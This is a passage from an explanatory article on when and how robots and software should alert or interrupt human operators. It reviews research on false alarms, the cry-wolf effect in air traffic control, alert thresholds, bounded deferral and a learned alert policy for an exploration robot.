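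Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. In Jackson's *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), participants monitored two drones. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, although it was perfectly reliable. In a fleet, one robot with a muddy sensor could slow the operator's response to the others, so it makes sense to repair that sensor before adjusting the whole fleet's thresholds.

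### When is an aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of earlier experiments estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70 percent. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues reanalysed 12 studies for the FAA with more formal methods and estimated the threshold at 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent. That interval is too wide to treat 70 percent as a firm cutoff. Rein and colleagues also found no statistically reliable link between an aid's benefit and its false-alarm rate, its detection rate or the share of its alerts that were true.

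"Percent correct" is also a poor measure when faults are rare, because it counts every check with no fault and no alert as a success. In the earlier calculation, where a robot had 10 faults in 10,000 checks, software that never sent an alert would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Rein and colleagues encountered this problem with the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The software scored above the range when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly predicted no conflict, and below the range when they left those pairs out.

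The 2007 review also covered only experiments in which people could see all the information the aid used. An aid that would be useless to a student who can monitor one gauge unaided might still be a large improvement for an operator who can't monitor 20 robots in different buildings without help.

### One operator and several robots

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny had each participant manage four simulated ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinated the robots and suggested changes to their routes. RoboLeader was prone to either false alarms or misses, and its reliability was either 60 or 90 percent.

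Participants with better spatial ability did better on the tasks that needed the most visual scanning. Attentional control, the ability to focus and switch between tasks, mattered more for the secondary tasks that participants handled alongside the robots.

Attentional control may determine which kind of error is worse. An earlier US Army experiment combined the jobs of gunner and robot operator, and gave participants imperfect cues to the gunner's targets. False alarms did more harm than misses to participants who rated their attentional control as high, while the opposite was true for those who rated it as low. A plausible explanation is that people who divide their attention well can find targets without the cues, so a missing cue affects them less. A company that tests its alerts only on its best operators could therefore choose a threshold that doesn't suit most of the others.

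In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019), 131 people supervised several simulated drones. Their accuracy fell over time, and fell further when the automation was less reliable. Their stress at the time predicted their performance, but their personality traits did not.

### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

If false alarms weaken compliance, we would expect people who get many of them to ignore some true alerts and respond late to others. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) cites aircraft collisions that were partly blamed on it.

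A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), looked for the effect in live traffic, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. It recorded whether each alert was true, whether and when an aircraft changed its path in response, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. Yet facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, late responses or breaches of the minimum spacing. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded.

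That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory results. A controller's main job is to watch the aircraft, so the alert backs up something they are already doing. For the student pilots, monitoring the gauges was a side task that competed with flying and searching.

Controllers also have more time to check an alert. The alerting software looks two to three minutes ahead, according to Rein and colleagues. A ten-second check takes up a third of a 30-second gauge failure, but only about 8 percent of a two-minute warning. A false conflict alert may also damage trust less than a false gauge alarm, because it often involves two aircraft that were worth checking.

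The study is weaker evidence about alerts in general. It covers only five facilities, so the comparison is rough, and radar tracks can't show how much an alert distracted anyone. Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally think the Conflict Probe produces unacceptably many false and nuisance alerts, so false alerts may do harm even when there are no late responses.

Other facilities have much higher rates. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in US en-route control were nuisances. Its definition of a nuisance is broader than "false", which may explain part of the difference. In the West African airspace studied in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Controllers who can cope with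 half their alerts being false might not be able to cope with nearly all of them being false.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a detector estimates the probability *q* that a robot needs help. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed event costs *M*, staying silent has an expected cost of *qM*, and an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*. The detector should therefore send an alert when

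*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm does 5 units of harm and a missed event does 495 (both figures are invented), the agent should alert whenever the probability of an event is above 1 percent. But the drone experiments suggest that false alarms also slow operators' responses to later alerts. If that adds 20 units of harm to each false alarm, the threshold rises to about 4.8 percent. Missed events also make operators less willing to trust the agent to alert them, so they spend time checking robots that are working normally. If that adds 500 units to each missed event, the threshold falls to about 2.5 percent.

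These extra harms vary with the job, which may be why two experiments support opposite design choices. Dixon and colleagues found false alarms more harmful than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft and found that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on other tasks.

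Misses did little harm in the gauge experiment because students caught 95 percent of the faults that the aid missed. They had only one gauge to check, on the same screen as the ball they were tracking. An operator with many robots would catch far fewer. In the eye-tracking study, pilots using the miss-prone aid spent 18.6 percent of their gaze on the gauges of a single drone. At that rate, five drones would take up 93 percent of their gaze, compared with about 57 percent for the aid prone to false alarms. Larger fleets are therefore a reason to accept more false alarms, provided the operator can check each one quickly.

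A delay threshold avoids some of this tradeoff when the robot can safely wait. Like a less sensitive detector, it removes brief false alarms, but operators can still rely on silence. If they know that a "stuck" alert comes after 30 seconds, they can infer from silence that the system has found no robot stuck for longer than that, and get on with other work. They could not safely do this if the detector missed three stuck robots in ten at random.

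## Holding a message until the operator is free

An operator who does other work between alerts will usually be in the middle of a task when the next one arrives. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who interrupted their preflight checklist to take a call from air traffic control. They never returned to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed. The call was worth making because it contained new taxiing instructions and a weather warning, but it came at a bad time.

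Deferral means holding a message until the operator is less busy. It differs from waiting to see whether a robot recovers on its own, because the system may hold the message even when the robot certainly needs help.

### Four ways to interrupt someone

McFarlane gives the example of an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents look for information that could affect the drone's mission. With immediate interruption, an agent's alert stops the operator's work. With negotiated interruption, the agent signals that it has information, and the operator decides when to look. With mediated interruption, a separate program chooses when to deliver the alert. With scheduled interruption, alerts arrive only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

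He compared the four methods in an experiment in which 36 people played a video game, moving stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. In each round of four and a half minutes, 80 small matching puzzles also arrived, each covering the game, which kept running underneath. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced a puzzle and the player pressed a key to open it. The scheduled version showed puzzles every 25 seconds. The mediated version counted the jumpers on the screen and held puzzles back when there were several, unless too many puzzles were waiting.

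| Method | Jumpers saved | Promptness on puzzles | Puzzles completed | Players' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Middle | Best | Among the most | 6 |
| Negotiated | Most | Among the slowest | Among the fewest | 17 |
| Mediated | Middle | Middle | Among the most | 7 |
| Scheduled | Fewest | Among the slowest | Among the fewest | 5 |

McFarlane concludes that negotiated interruption is the best choice overall. Immediate interruption is better where small differences in promptness are critical, but it led to the most wrong answers on the puzzles.

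The scheduled version probably did badly because about seven puzzles had built up by each 25-second mark, and players had to finish them all before they could see the game again. Some players had a similar problem with negotiation. They let puzzles pile up while the game was busy, then lost track of the jumpers while clearing the whole queue. An operator who can postpone any message may likewise leave an important one waiting too long.

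In the experiment, the mediated version did not save detectably more jumpers than immediate interruption. This is a reason for caution about letting software choose when to interrupt, although a count of jumpers is a crude measure of how busy someone is.

Players tended to do best with the method they preferred, and their earlier ratings of their own skills predicted nothing, so it makes sense to let operators try several methods before choosing one. Experience may also affect the choice. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), most people who supervised robots remotely preferred the robot to ask for help, but experts preferred to decide when to step in.

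### Interrupting in mid-task or at a break

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested the effect of an interruption's timing alone. Fifty people did short computer tasks, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. At intervals, a window covered the screen with another task that took about 20 seconds, such as choosing a title for a news story. Half the participants got these windows about halfway through a task and the other half got them between tasks, so both groups had the same work.

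| Measure | Windows between tasks | Windows in mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per ten tasks | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Annoyance (scale of 1 to 25) | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Rise in anxiety (scale of 20 to 80) | 6.3 | 11.7 |

In the mid-task group, interruptions made tasks 3 to 27 percent slower, not counting the time spent on the window. Counting words slowed from 15.3 to 19.3 seconds, while filling in a form, which takes little memory, hardly slowed. Windows between tasks caused no measurable slowdown. The difference in speed was too small to detect when Bailey and Konstan compared the two groups directly, so the evidence on errors and strain is stronger than the evidence on time.

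The group interrupted mid-task made as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption reserve some attention for it. If so, badly timed alerts could make an operator less accurate even when none arrive.

Most of these tasks took 15 to 50 seconds, so waiting from the halfway point to the next break would have delayed a window by roughly 8 to 25 seconds. The tasks also had obvious endings, which is often not true of steering a robot through a crowded warehouse.

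A field study of programmers found a similar pattern. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers used an assistant that made 229 unprompted offers of code quality suggestions over five days. Developers engaged with 52 percent of the offers that came at natural breaks, such as just after they committed finished code. They dismissed 62 percent of those that came mid-task, such as after they declined one of the assistant's edits. Timing may explain only part of the difference, because someone who has just rejected one suggestion might not want another from the same assistant at any time.

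### Bounded deferral

A system that waits for a natural break may wait a long time. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a method called bounded deferral, which limits the wait:

1. The designer or the user sets a maximum wait for each type of message.
2. When a message arrives, the system checks whether the person is busy. If not, it delivers the message at once.
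3. If the person is busy, the system holds the message and delivers it as soon as they become free.
4. If they are still busy when the maximum wait runs out, the system delivers the message anyway.

To find out how long such waits would be, Horvitz and his co-authors analysed data from 113 colleagues at Microsoft. Each had written rules that defined when they were busy, based on their computer activity and conversation near their desk. Over three working days, the software logged 4,803 busy spells. They lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within one to two minutes.

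#### How long a message waits

The paper calls these durations an upper bound on the wait, because a message usually arrives partway through a busy spell. A message waits no longer than the spell it arrives in, but the average wait can be longer than the average spell, because more messages arrive during long spells.

Suppose someone has nine busy spells of 10 seconds and one of 110 seconds. The average spell is 20 seconds. But the long one makes up 55 percent of their busy time, so 55 percent of held messages arrive during it and wait 55 seconds on average. The rest wait five seconds, and the average over all held messages is 32.5 seconds. In general, if busy spells have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and messages arrive at random, the average wait with no limit is

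(*m*² + *s*²) / 2*m*

The Microsoft spells had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, which gives an average wait of about 53 seconds. If waits are exponentially distributed with that average, about a third of held messages would still be waiting after one minute, a tenth after two and a hundredth after four. With a two-minute limit, nine out of ten held messages would then reach the person at a free moment.

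Horvitz and his co-authors also replayed a week of email for two employees. With a four-minute limit, alerts that would have interrupted them while they were busy fell from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. For the second employee, a limit of little more than a minute was enough for urgent messages. The replay did not test whether either employee would have worked better or felt less strain.

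Some jobs need longer limits. In an earlier recording of two office workers, a software developer's most demanding spells averaged 202 seconds, so a message that arrived during one would wait at least 101 seconds on average. An operator steering a robot by hand is probably more like that developer than the typical office worker in the larger study.

#### Choosing the maximum wait

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the maximum wait as something to optimise. A simple version of the problem shows what it depends on. Let *d* be the harm done by each further second of delay, *B* the harm of interrupting a busy operator, *A* the harm of interrupting a free one, and *h* the chance that a busy operator becomes free in the next second. Waiting one more second is worthwhile if

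*h*(*B* − *A*) > *d*

With invented values of 60 for *B*, 10 for *A* and 2 percent for *h*, the left side is 1 unit. The system should therefore hold any message whose delay does less than 1 unit of harm a second.

A maximum wait makes sense because these numbers can change while a message is held. The harm of delay can grow, as when a battery runs down. The chance of a break can shrink, because someone who has been busy for five minutes is probably doing a long task. If none of the numbers ever changed, the system should either hold the message until the operator was free or send it immediately.

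### An example with three messages

At 10:00:00, a warehouse operator starts steering a robot out from between two racks, a job that will take two minutes without interruptions. Three other robots then send messages.

| Message | Arrives | Maximum wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery will run out in 20 minutes | 10:00:10 | 10 minutes | The drive to a charger takes 6 minutes and reassigning the robot's load takes 2, which leaves 2 in reserve |
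| Pallet blocking an aisle | 10:00:40 | 90 seconds | One robot is idle but safe |
| Person in the work area | 10:01:30 | None | Someone could get hurt |

The robot that detects the person should stop without waiting for the operator. The operator's job is to find out why the person is there and whether other robots should stop too. Suppose this job takes 80 seconds.

| Time | What the operator is doing | What reaches the operator |
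|---|---|---|
| 10:00:10 | Steering | Nothing; the system holds the battery message |
| 10:00:40 | Steering | Nothing; the system holds the aisle message |
| 10:01:30 | Stops steering to check on the person | The alert about the person, at once |
| 10:02:10 | Still checking on the person | The aisle message, because its 90 seconds are up; the operator leaves it for later |
| 10:02:50 | Goes back to steering | Nothing |
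| 10:03:20 | Finishes steering | The battery message, after 3 minutes 10 seconds |

The battery message arrives at a good moment with plenty of time left, but the system should update it because the robot now has about 17 minutes of power instead of 20.

The aisle message arrived during a possible emergency. The 90-second limit was reasonable for an operator who was only steering, but it made no allowance for a safety alert. The software could pause the timer on routine messages while a safety alert is open, and pass them to another operator if the alert stays open too long. A three-minute limit would also have solved the problem, but it would have left the blocked robot idle for another 70 seconds.

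### Robots that check whether a person is busy

Software can detect when an operator is steering a robot, but a robot that drives up to someone on a factory floor has to judge from its sensors whether that person is free. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) tested such a robot with 42 people in a mock factory. Participants built structures from wooden pieces and had breaks when they could sit on a couch or use their phones. Meanwhile, the robot kept coming in to ask for help with its own structure.

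The robot first stopped at a point from which it could watch the person. With 14 participants, it waited a random time before approaching. With another 14, a model judged whether the person could be interrupted from their posture, face direction and surrounding objects, and the robot approached after 2.5 seconds of unbroken "yes" judgements. With the remaining 14, a hidden human watched the robot's video and chose when it should approach.

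| Measure | Random | Model | Hidden human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions in mid-build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Average wait before approaching, if the person was building when the robot came in | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Average wait before approaching, if the person was idle | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Median time from request to help, if the person was building when the robot came in | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
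| Median number of requests each person ignored | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

People rated the robot as better timed and more considerate when the model set its timing than when its waits were random, and highest when the hidden human set it. Their own output did not change, probably because they could ignore the robot when they were busy. The difference in response time between the model and random waiting could be due to chance.

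Banerjee and colleagues conclude that good timing made the robot more efficient. But they exclude the time it spent watching because it could have been looking for someone else to ask. Adding the average wait to the median response time gives rough totals of 65 seconds for random timing, 67 for the model and 188 for the hidden human. These totals leave out ignored requests, each of which delayed the robot by two minutes. A robot with nobody else to ask and nothing else to do may therefore get help later if it waits for a better moment to ask.

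*Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects* (Banerjee, Silva and Chernova, 2018), a fuller account of the same work, distinguishes how interruptible a person is from whether the robot should interrupt them, because the second also depends on urgency. Its scale separates busy people whom the robot may interrupt if necessary from people it should leave alone. In bounded deferral, the maximum wait accounts for urgency, so the model only has to estimate how busy the person is.

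#### Questions that are harder to answer later

A question may need more explanation if it is held until later. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people tidy a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a household robot. The robot needed to learn things such as who owned a mug and where it belonged. It asked its questions during the tidying in one version and at the end in another.

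Participants said they had to reconstruct less of the context when the robot asked during the task, because the object was usually still in front of them. Eleven of the 18 ranked that version first, ahead of the delayed questions and a version in which they had to start the teaching themselves. Some still felt interrupted, and overall workload did not differ significantly.

These questions were about what the person was already doing. In the warehouse example, a question about the robot between the racks should reach the operator straight away, while they have its camera feed open. A question about the blocked aisle is unrelated to what they are doing, so it can wait.

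### Wrong guesses, stale messages and queues

Deferral depends on the agent correctly guessing whether the operator is free. Someone who has stopped typing may be free, or may be studying a camera image. Horvitz and his co-authors relied on people's own rules for "busy" and did not test whether interruptions at "free" moments did less harm. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), a wearable assistant guided people through tasks and sometimes misjudged when a step was over. One participant was still scooping peanut butter when it announced the next step. The participants who noticed such errors found them acceptable, but they were making food, so the finding may not apply to people steering a machine.

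Even people disagree about the right moment to interrupt. Banerjee and colleagues gave the same instructions to two hidden people controlling a robot. One never interrupted a build, while the other liked to send the robot in just as a person was finishing, and about 9 percent of the time that person was still building.

A model that switches rapidly between "busy" and "free" is a problem because a single mistaken "free" releases every held message. Two of the models Banerjee and colleagues considered scored well on recorded data but switched rapidly on the real robot. Requiring 2.5 seconds of consistent judgements works like the on-delay in a process plant, applied to the operator's state instead of the machine's.

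Messages can also become outdated while they are held. If a colleague moves the pallet after a minute, an alert about the aisle sends the operator to look at a problem that no longer exists. The system should check the condition again just before delivery, and update or drop the message. It should still log dropped messages, since an aisle blocked six times a day needs attention even if each blockage is brief.

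Held messages tend to arrive together when the operator becomes free. McFarlane's mediated version limited this by letting puzzles through whenever more than six were waiting, even at the busiest times. A warehouse system could instead sort the queue by urgency and merge messages with the same cause. It could also pause briefly before delivering them. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, windows that appeared straight after a hard task annoyed people more than those that appeared after an easy one, and one participant wanted a break first.

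Deferral also means that a busy operator can't tell from silence whether all is well or the system is holding a message. Some operators may start checking for themselves. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off email notifications for a week, some opened their email less often, but others opened it more. It would help to show a small count of held messages and let the operator open them at any time. This would also restore some of the control that McFarlane's players liked.

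Having that control may reassure people even if they rarely use it. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026), customers of a robot waiter had a button to report mistakes. They pressed it 8 times in 50 orders, and their average anxiety was 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for an earlier group without the button. The robot also got more orders right with the button, which may explain part of the difference in anxiety.

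Holding messages does little to help an operator who is almost never free. Suppose a message would have to wait ten minutes on average for a break, but the system holds it for at most 90 seconds. If waits are exponentially distributed, only about one message in seven will reach the operator at a free moment, and the other six will interrupt them after a 90-second delay.

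## An exploration robot: fixed thresholds against a learned alert policy

Deferral can help time an alert better, but the operator may still be unable to do anything about the problem. Jiang and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built an alert policy based on whether the operator can help. Their robot explores and maps places such as tunnels. When it gets stuck or keeps covering the same ground, a remote operator can place a waypoint on its map. The robot drives there and then resumes exploring alone.

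They compared two ways of deciding when to alert the operator: a fixed rule, and a policy that software learned from past missions.

### The fixed rule

The fixed rule sends a "stuck" alert, much like SRI's, if the robot moves less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds. It sends an "inefficiency" alert if the explored area does not grow for 10 seconds, which catches a robot that keeps moving but finds nothing new.

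The second condition can easily cause unwanted alerts. Suppose a robot reaches a dead end and has to drive back through 20 metres of tunnel it has already mapped. At half a metre a second the trip takes 40 seconds, so the operator gets an alert after 10 seconds, even though the robot is doing the right thing.

Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds by testing many combinations on separate practice missions. They describe no suppression interval for the rule.

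### How the learned policy works

The learned policy uses recent readings of the robot's speed, its change in position, the area explored so far and the time since the last alert, along with maps of nearby obstacles. Because it uses several readings over time instead of one, it can distinguish a robot that is slowing to a halt from one that is starting to recover. The time since the last alert lets it learn how far apart alerts should be.

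The software uses these inputs to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make if the operator helps. Training the software to make these predictions helps it pick out the information that matters for the alert decision, but the predictions don't trigger alerts directly.

#### Learning from logged missions

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn the most over time. Learning to alert this way on live missions would subject operators to many badly timed alerts. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses only a record of past missions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the method as training on a fixed record and deploying the software only after training is complete.

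The drawback is that the software can't test its estimates. If the record contains no alerts from steep slopes, the software may badly overestimate the value of sending an alert there, and no bad result during training will correct the estimate. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk with a method that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the record.

At each step, the policy estimates the total future reward if it alerts now and if it stays silent, and it picks the higher. Each estimate has the form

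*Q* ≈ *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + … + *γⁿ*⁻¹*rₙ*₋₁ + *γⁿQ′*

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards over the next *n* steps, *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *Q′* is the better of the two estimates at the end of those steps.

The training data came from 134 missions in simulated tunnels, cut into more than 99,000 short sequences. Each mission supplied about 740 sequences on average, so the data are much less varied than 99,000 independent sequences would be. The team took the human interventions from one of its earlier studies and added simulated ones. In that study the robot never asked for help and each person could step in only once per mission, so the data can't be used to learn how people respond to repeated alerts.

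#### Rewards and penalties

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a time step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| Alert, the operator helps, and the area grows | +6 to +11 |
| Alert, the operator helps, and the area does not grow | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helps, and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Alert, nobody helps, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

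The reward for successful help is 1 + 10 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵍ), where *g* is the growth in explored area. It is about 8.3 when *g* is 1 and 10.9 when *g* is 5, and it cannot exceed 11. The reward is therefore hardly larger when help opens up a new tunnel than when it adds a small room.

The penalty for a useless alert is small by comparison. If we count only the rewards for alerts and assume the operator always helps, an alert is worth sending even if it leads to progress only one time in seven. The rewards in the table don't depend on what the operator is doing, so the policy earns the same for interrupting an idle operator as for interrupting one in the middle of an urgent job. It estimates the benefit of an alert but leaves out most of the burden of the interruption.

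An alert also earns the full reward if the robot would have recovered without help. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments from the simulation with and without help to check whether it made a difference. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

### Results in simulation

The simulation used 100 runs on maps that were not in the training data. The simulated operators were modelled on novices in half the runs and on experts in the other half, and all of them responded to alerts immediately. The fixed rule and the learned policy were compared with two other methods. A two-score rule sent an alert when the robot's predicted progress was below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 with it. LinUCB, an established learning method, based each alert decision only on the immediate reward.

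| Policy | Area, expert help (m²) | Area, novice help (m²) | Recovery time, expert help | Recovery time, novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 | 190 | 71 s | 101 s |
| Two-score rule | 219 | 205 | 44 s | 64 s |
| LinUCB | 224 | 206 | 39 s | 57 s |
| Learned policy without the two predictions | 220 | 199 | 40 s | 46 s |
| Full learned policy | 232 | 217 | 29 s | 41 s |

The published averages imply that the fixed rule sent about 24 alerts per mission with expert help and 40 with novice help, compared with about 11 and 13 for the learned policy. Poor help leaves the robot stuck, so it keeps sending alerts if its rule doesn't account for the quality of the help.

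The learned policy explored more area than the fixed rule, and the two-score rule achieved more than half of that gain. Without the two predictions, the learned policy explored no more area than LinUCB. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting what the robot and the operator can each achieve, and less from the more elaborate learning method.

### Twenty people and a real robot

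Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also reviewed images of objects the robot had detected, accepting or rejecting its labels. When an alert arrived, they decided whether the robot needed help.

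| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 | Yes |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 | Yes |
| Success per alert | – | 0.47 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 | Yes |
| Recovery time | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s | No |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 | No |
| Perceived usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 | No |

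With the learned policy, the robot explored 14 percent more area than with the fixed rule and 19 percent more than with no alerts. Switching from no alerts to the fixed rule produced only about a quarter of the learned policy's total gain in area, but almost two-thirds of its total reduction in workload. Most of the reduction in workload therefore seems to have come from having any alerts, whereas better-chosen alerts seem to explain most of the extra exploration. Participants said that alerts spared them from constantly watching the robot while they checked images.

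Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session with the fixed rule and seven with the learned policy. Unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four, so most of the alerts the learned policy avoided would have been unsuccessful.

The study's definition of success slightly favours the learned policy. An alert counts as successful only if the operator helps and the robot makes progress before the next alert or the end of the session. Alerts came every 35 seconds on average with the fixed rule and every 56 seconds with the learned policy, so each fixed-rule alert had less time to succeed. The differences in success and in the number of alerts were only just statistically significant, while those in area and workload were more clearly so.

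With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on recovery time or trust, so the three results without a reliable difference don't show that the policies were equal.

#### What the comparison leaves out

A fixed rule with a suppression interval would have been a stronger baseline, because waiting a minute between alerts might have removed many repeats without any learning. The two-score rule and LinUCB were not tested with people either, so nobody knows whether they would have done as well as the learned policy in that test.

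The paper also doesn't report how accurately participants checked the images. That was the task the alerts interrupted, so the workload score is the only evidence of how disruptive the alerts were.

Jiang and colleagues studied only exploration, and they trained and judged the policy mainly on explored area. A robot inspecting a cracked wall might work perfectly for ten minutes without mapping anything new, so either policy would need a different measure of progress for that job.

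The short sessions are the most serious limit on any claim about alarm fatigue. Each participant received about 28 alerts, too few to show whether people would still respond after 500. At the study's rates, an eight-hour shift would bring 816 alerts with the fixed rule, about 430 of them unsuccessful, and 514 with the learned policy, about 190 of them unsuccessful. Both policies averaged more than ten alerts in ten minutes from a single robot, a rate that counts as an alarm flood in a process plant.

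### Who steps in, and when

The human data came from an earlier study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, which tested what people do when the robot sends no alerts. The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. They all watched the same recorded runs through four simulated tunnels and could place one waypoint in each run when they thought the robot needed it. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see what each waypoint achieved.

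Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. People with more experience gave it longer to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. That wait is close to the fixed rule's 12 seconds. Even an experienced participant admitted after one run that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

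The robot explored more after help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, but there was no reliable difference after help from novices. In one tunnel the robot did better alone than with help, because its only serious mistake came near the end and few people noticed it. The analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

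Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediate participants at only 4.2, though eight of the 27 participants gave no rating. Confidence ratings would therefore be of little use in deciding which operator a system should ask for help.

The study is weak grounds for giving novices and experts different alert settings. The researchers report that novices especially wanted the robot to ask for help, but expertise had no statistically significant effect on that preference, and the experienced group had only five people.

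A good alert policy may help novices partly because they can learn to leave the robot alone when it sends no alert, even if they would otherwise step in at the first pause. This may be one reason the robot explored more with fewer alerts in the Spot study, although Jiang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### The case for a predictable rule

Operators know what silence means under the fixed rule, as they do with any simple delay threshold, but silence from the learned policy is harder to interpret. In the Spot study, the policy alerted most often when it predicted that the robot would do badly alone and that the operator's help would work. So silence could mean that the robot is fine, or that it is stuck and the policy predicts that help would fail.

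The second case could be a serious problem because the prediction of how much help will achieve depends partly on the operator's past interventions. A novice whose first few attempts failed might receive fewer alerts and never get the practice to improve. A robot that is stuck in a dangerous place should alert someone even if the person on duty has a poor record. Always sending an alert after a fixed time without progress would prevent the worst cases.

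Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule because its triggers match what people already see as failure, such as a robot that has stopped. The difference was too small to be reliable, so their explanation is only a possibility.

Better evidence on predictability comes from computer menus. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) had 23 people find buttons using a toolbar whose contents kept changing. The predictable version held the eight buttons the person had used most recently, while the other version changed at random. Each version contained the right button either 50 or 70 percent of the time.

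Predictability raised people's sense of control from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 7 but did not make them faster. Higher accuracy cut the time for a set of tasks from 197 to 177 seconds and made the toolbar less frustrating. People were faster with an unpredictable toolbar that was 70 percent accurate than with a predictable one that was 50 percent accurate, and they found it more useful.

That result favours the learned policy, which had a similar lead in success per alert. But a wrong toolbar wastes about a second of its user's time, and nobody relies on a toolbar to find out when something has gone wrong.

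Predictable errors are also easier to work around. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which workers decided whether to accept a program's verdicts on a series of objects. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They earned more when the program's errors followed one simple pattern, such as always being wrong about small circles, than when the errors followed two patterns. An operator could similarly learn that the fixed rule misfires whenever the robot drives back from a dead end, and quickly dismiss those alerts.

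Learning such a pattern takes time. One worker in the game made most of her mistakes in roughly the first 45 rounds. Participants in the Spot study received about 17 alerts from the fixed rule, probably too few to learn its weaknesses, so short sessions may understate how well the rule would work for a regular operator. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictable performance can be worth a slight loss of accuracy, though whether exploring 12 percent less area is a slight loss depends on the mission.

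Operators could also set the thresholds themselves. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) cites a study in which participants worked faster with menus they had arranged themselves than with menus that rearranged automatically, and most preferred the menus they had arranged. It also notes that changing settings takes attention, which is scarce during urgent work, so operators should choose their thresholds before a mission starts.

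### Putting a price on each question

A robot can also learn how much its questions burden the person who answers them. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, did this for a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. The robot can decide for itself how to pick up a piece of food or ask the person. To estimate the burden, the researchers had 106 people answer a robot's questions, often while doing another task, and rate the workload. Fourteen of them had limited mobility. The resulting model predicts the workload of the next question from the earlier questions.

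The robot asks when

*G* > *w* × predicted workload

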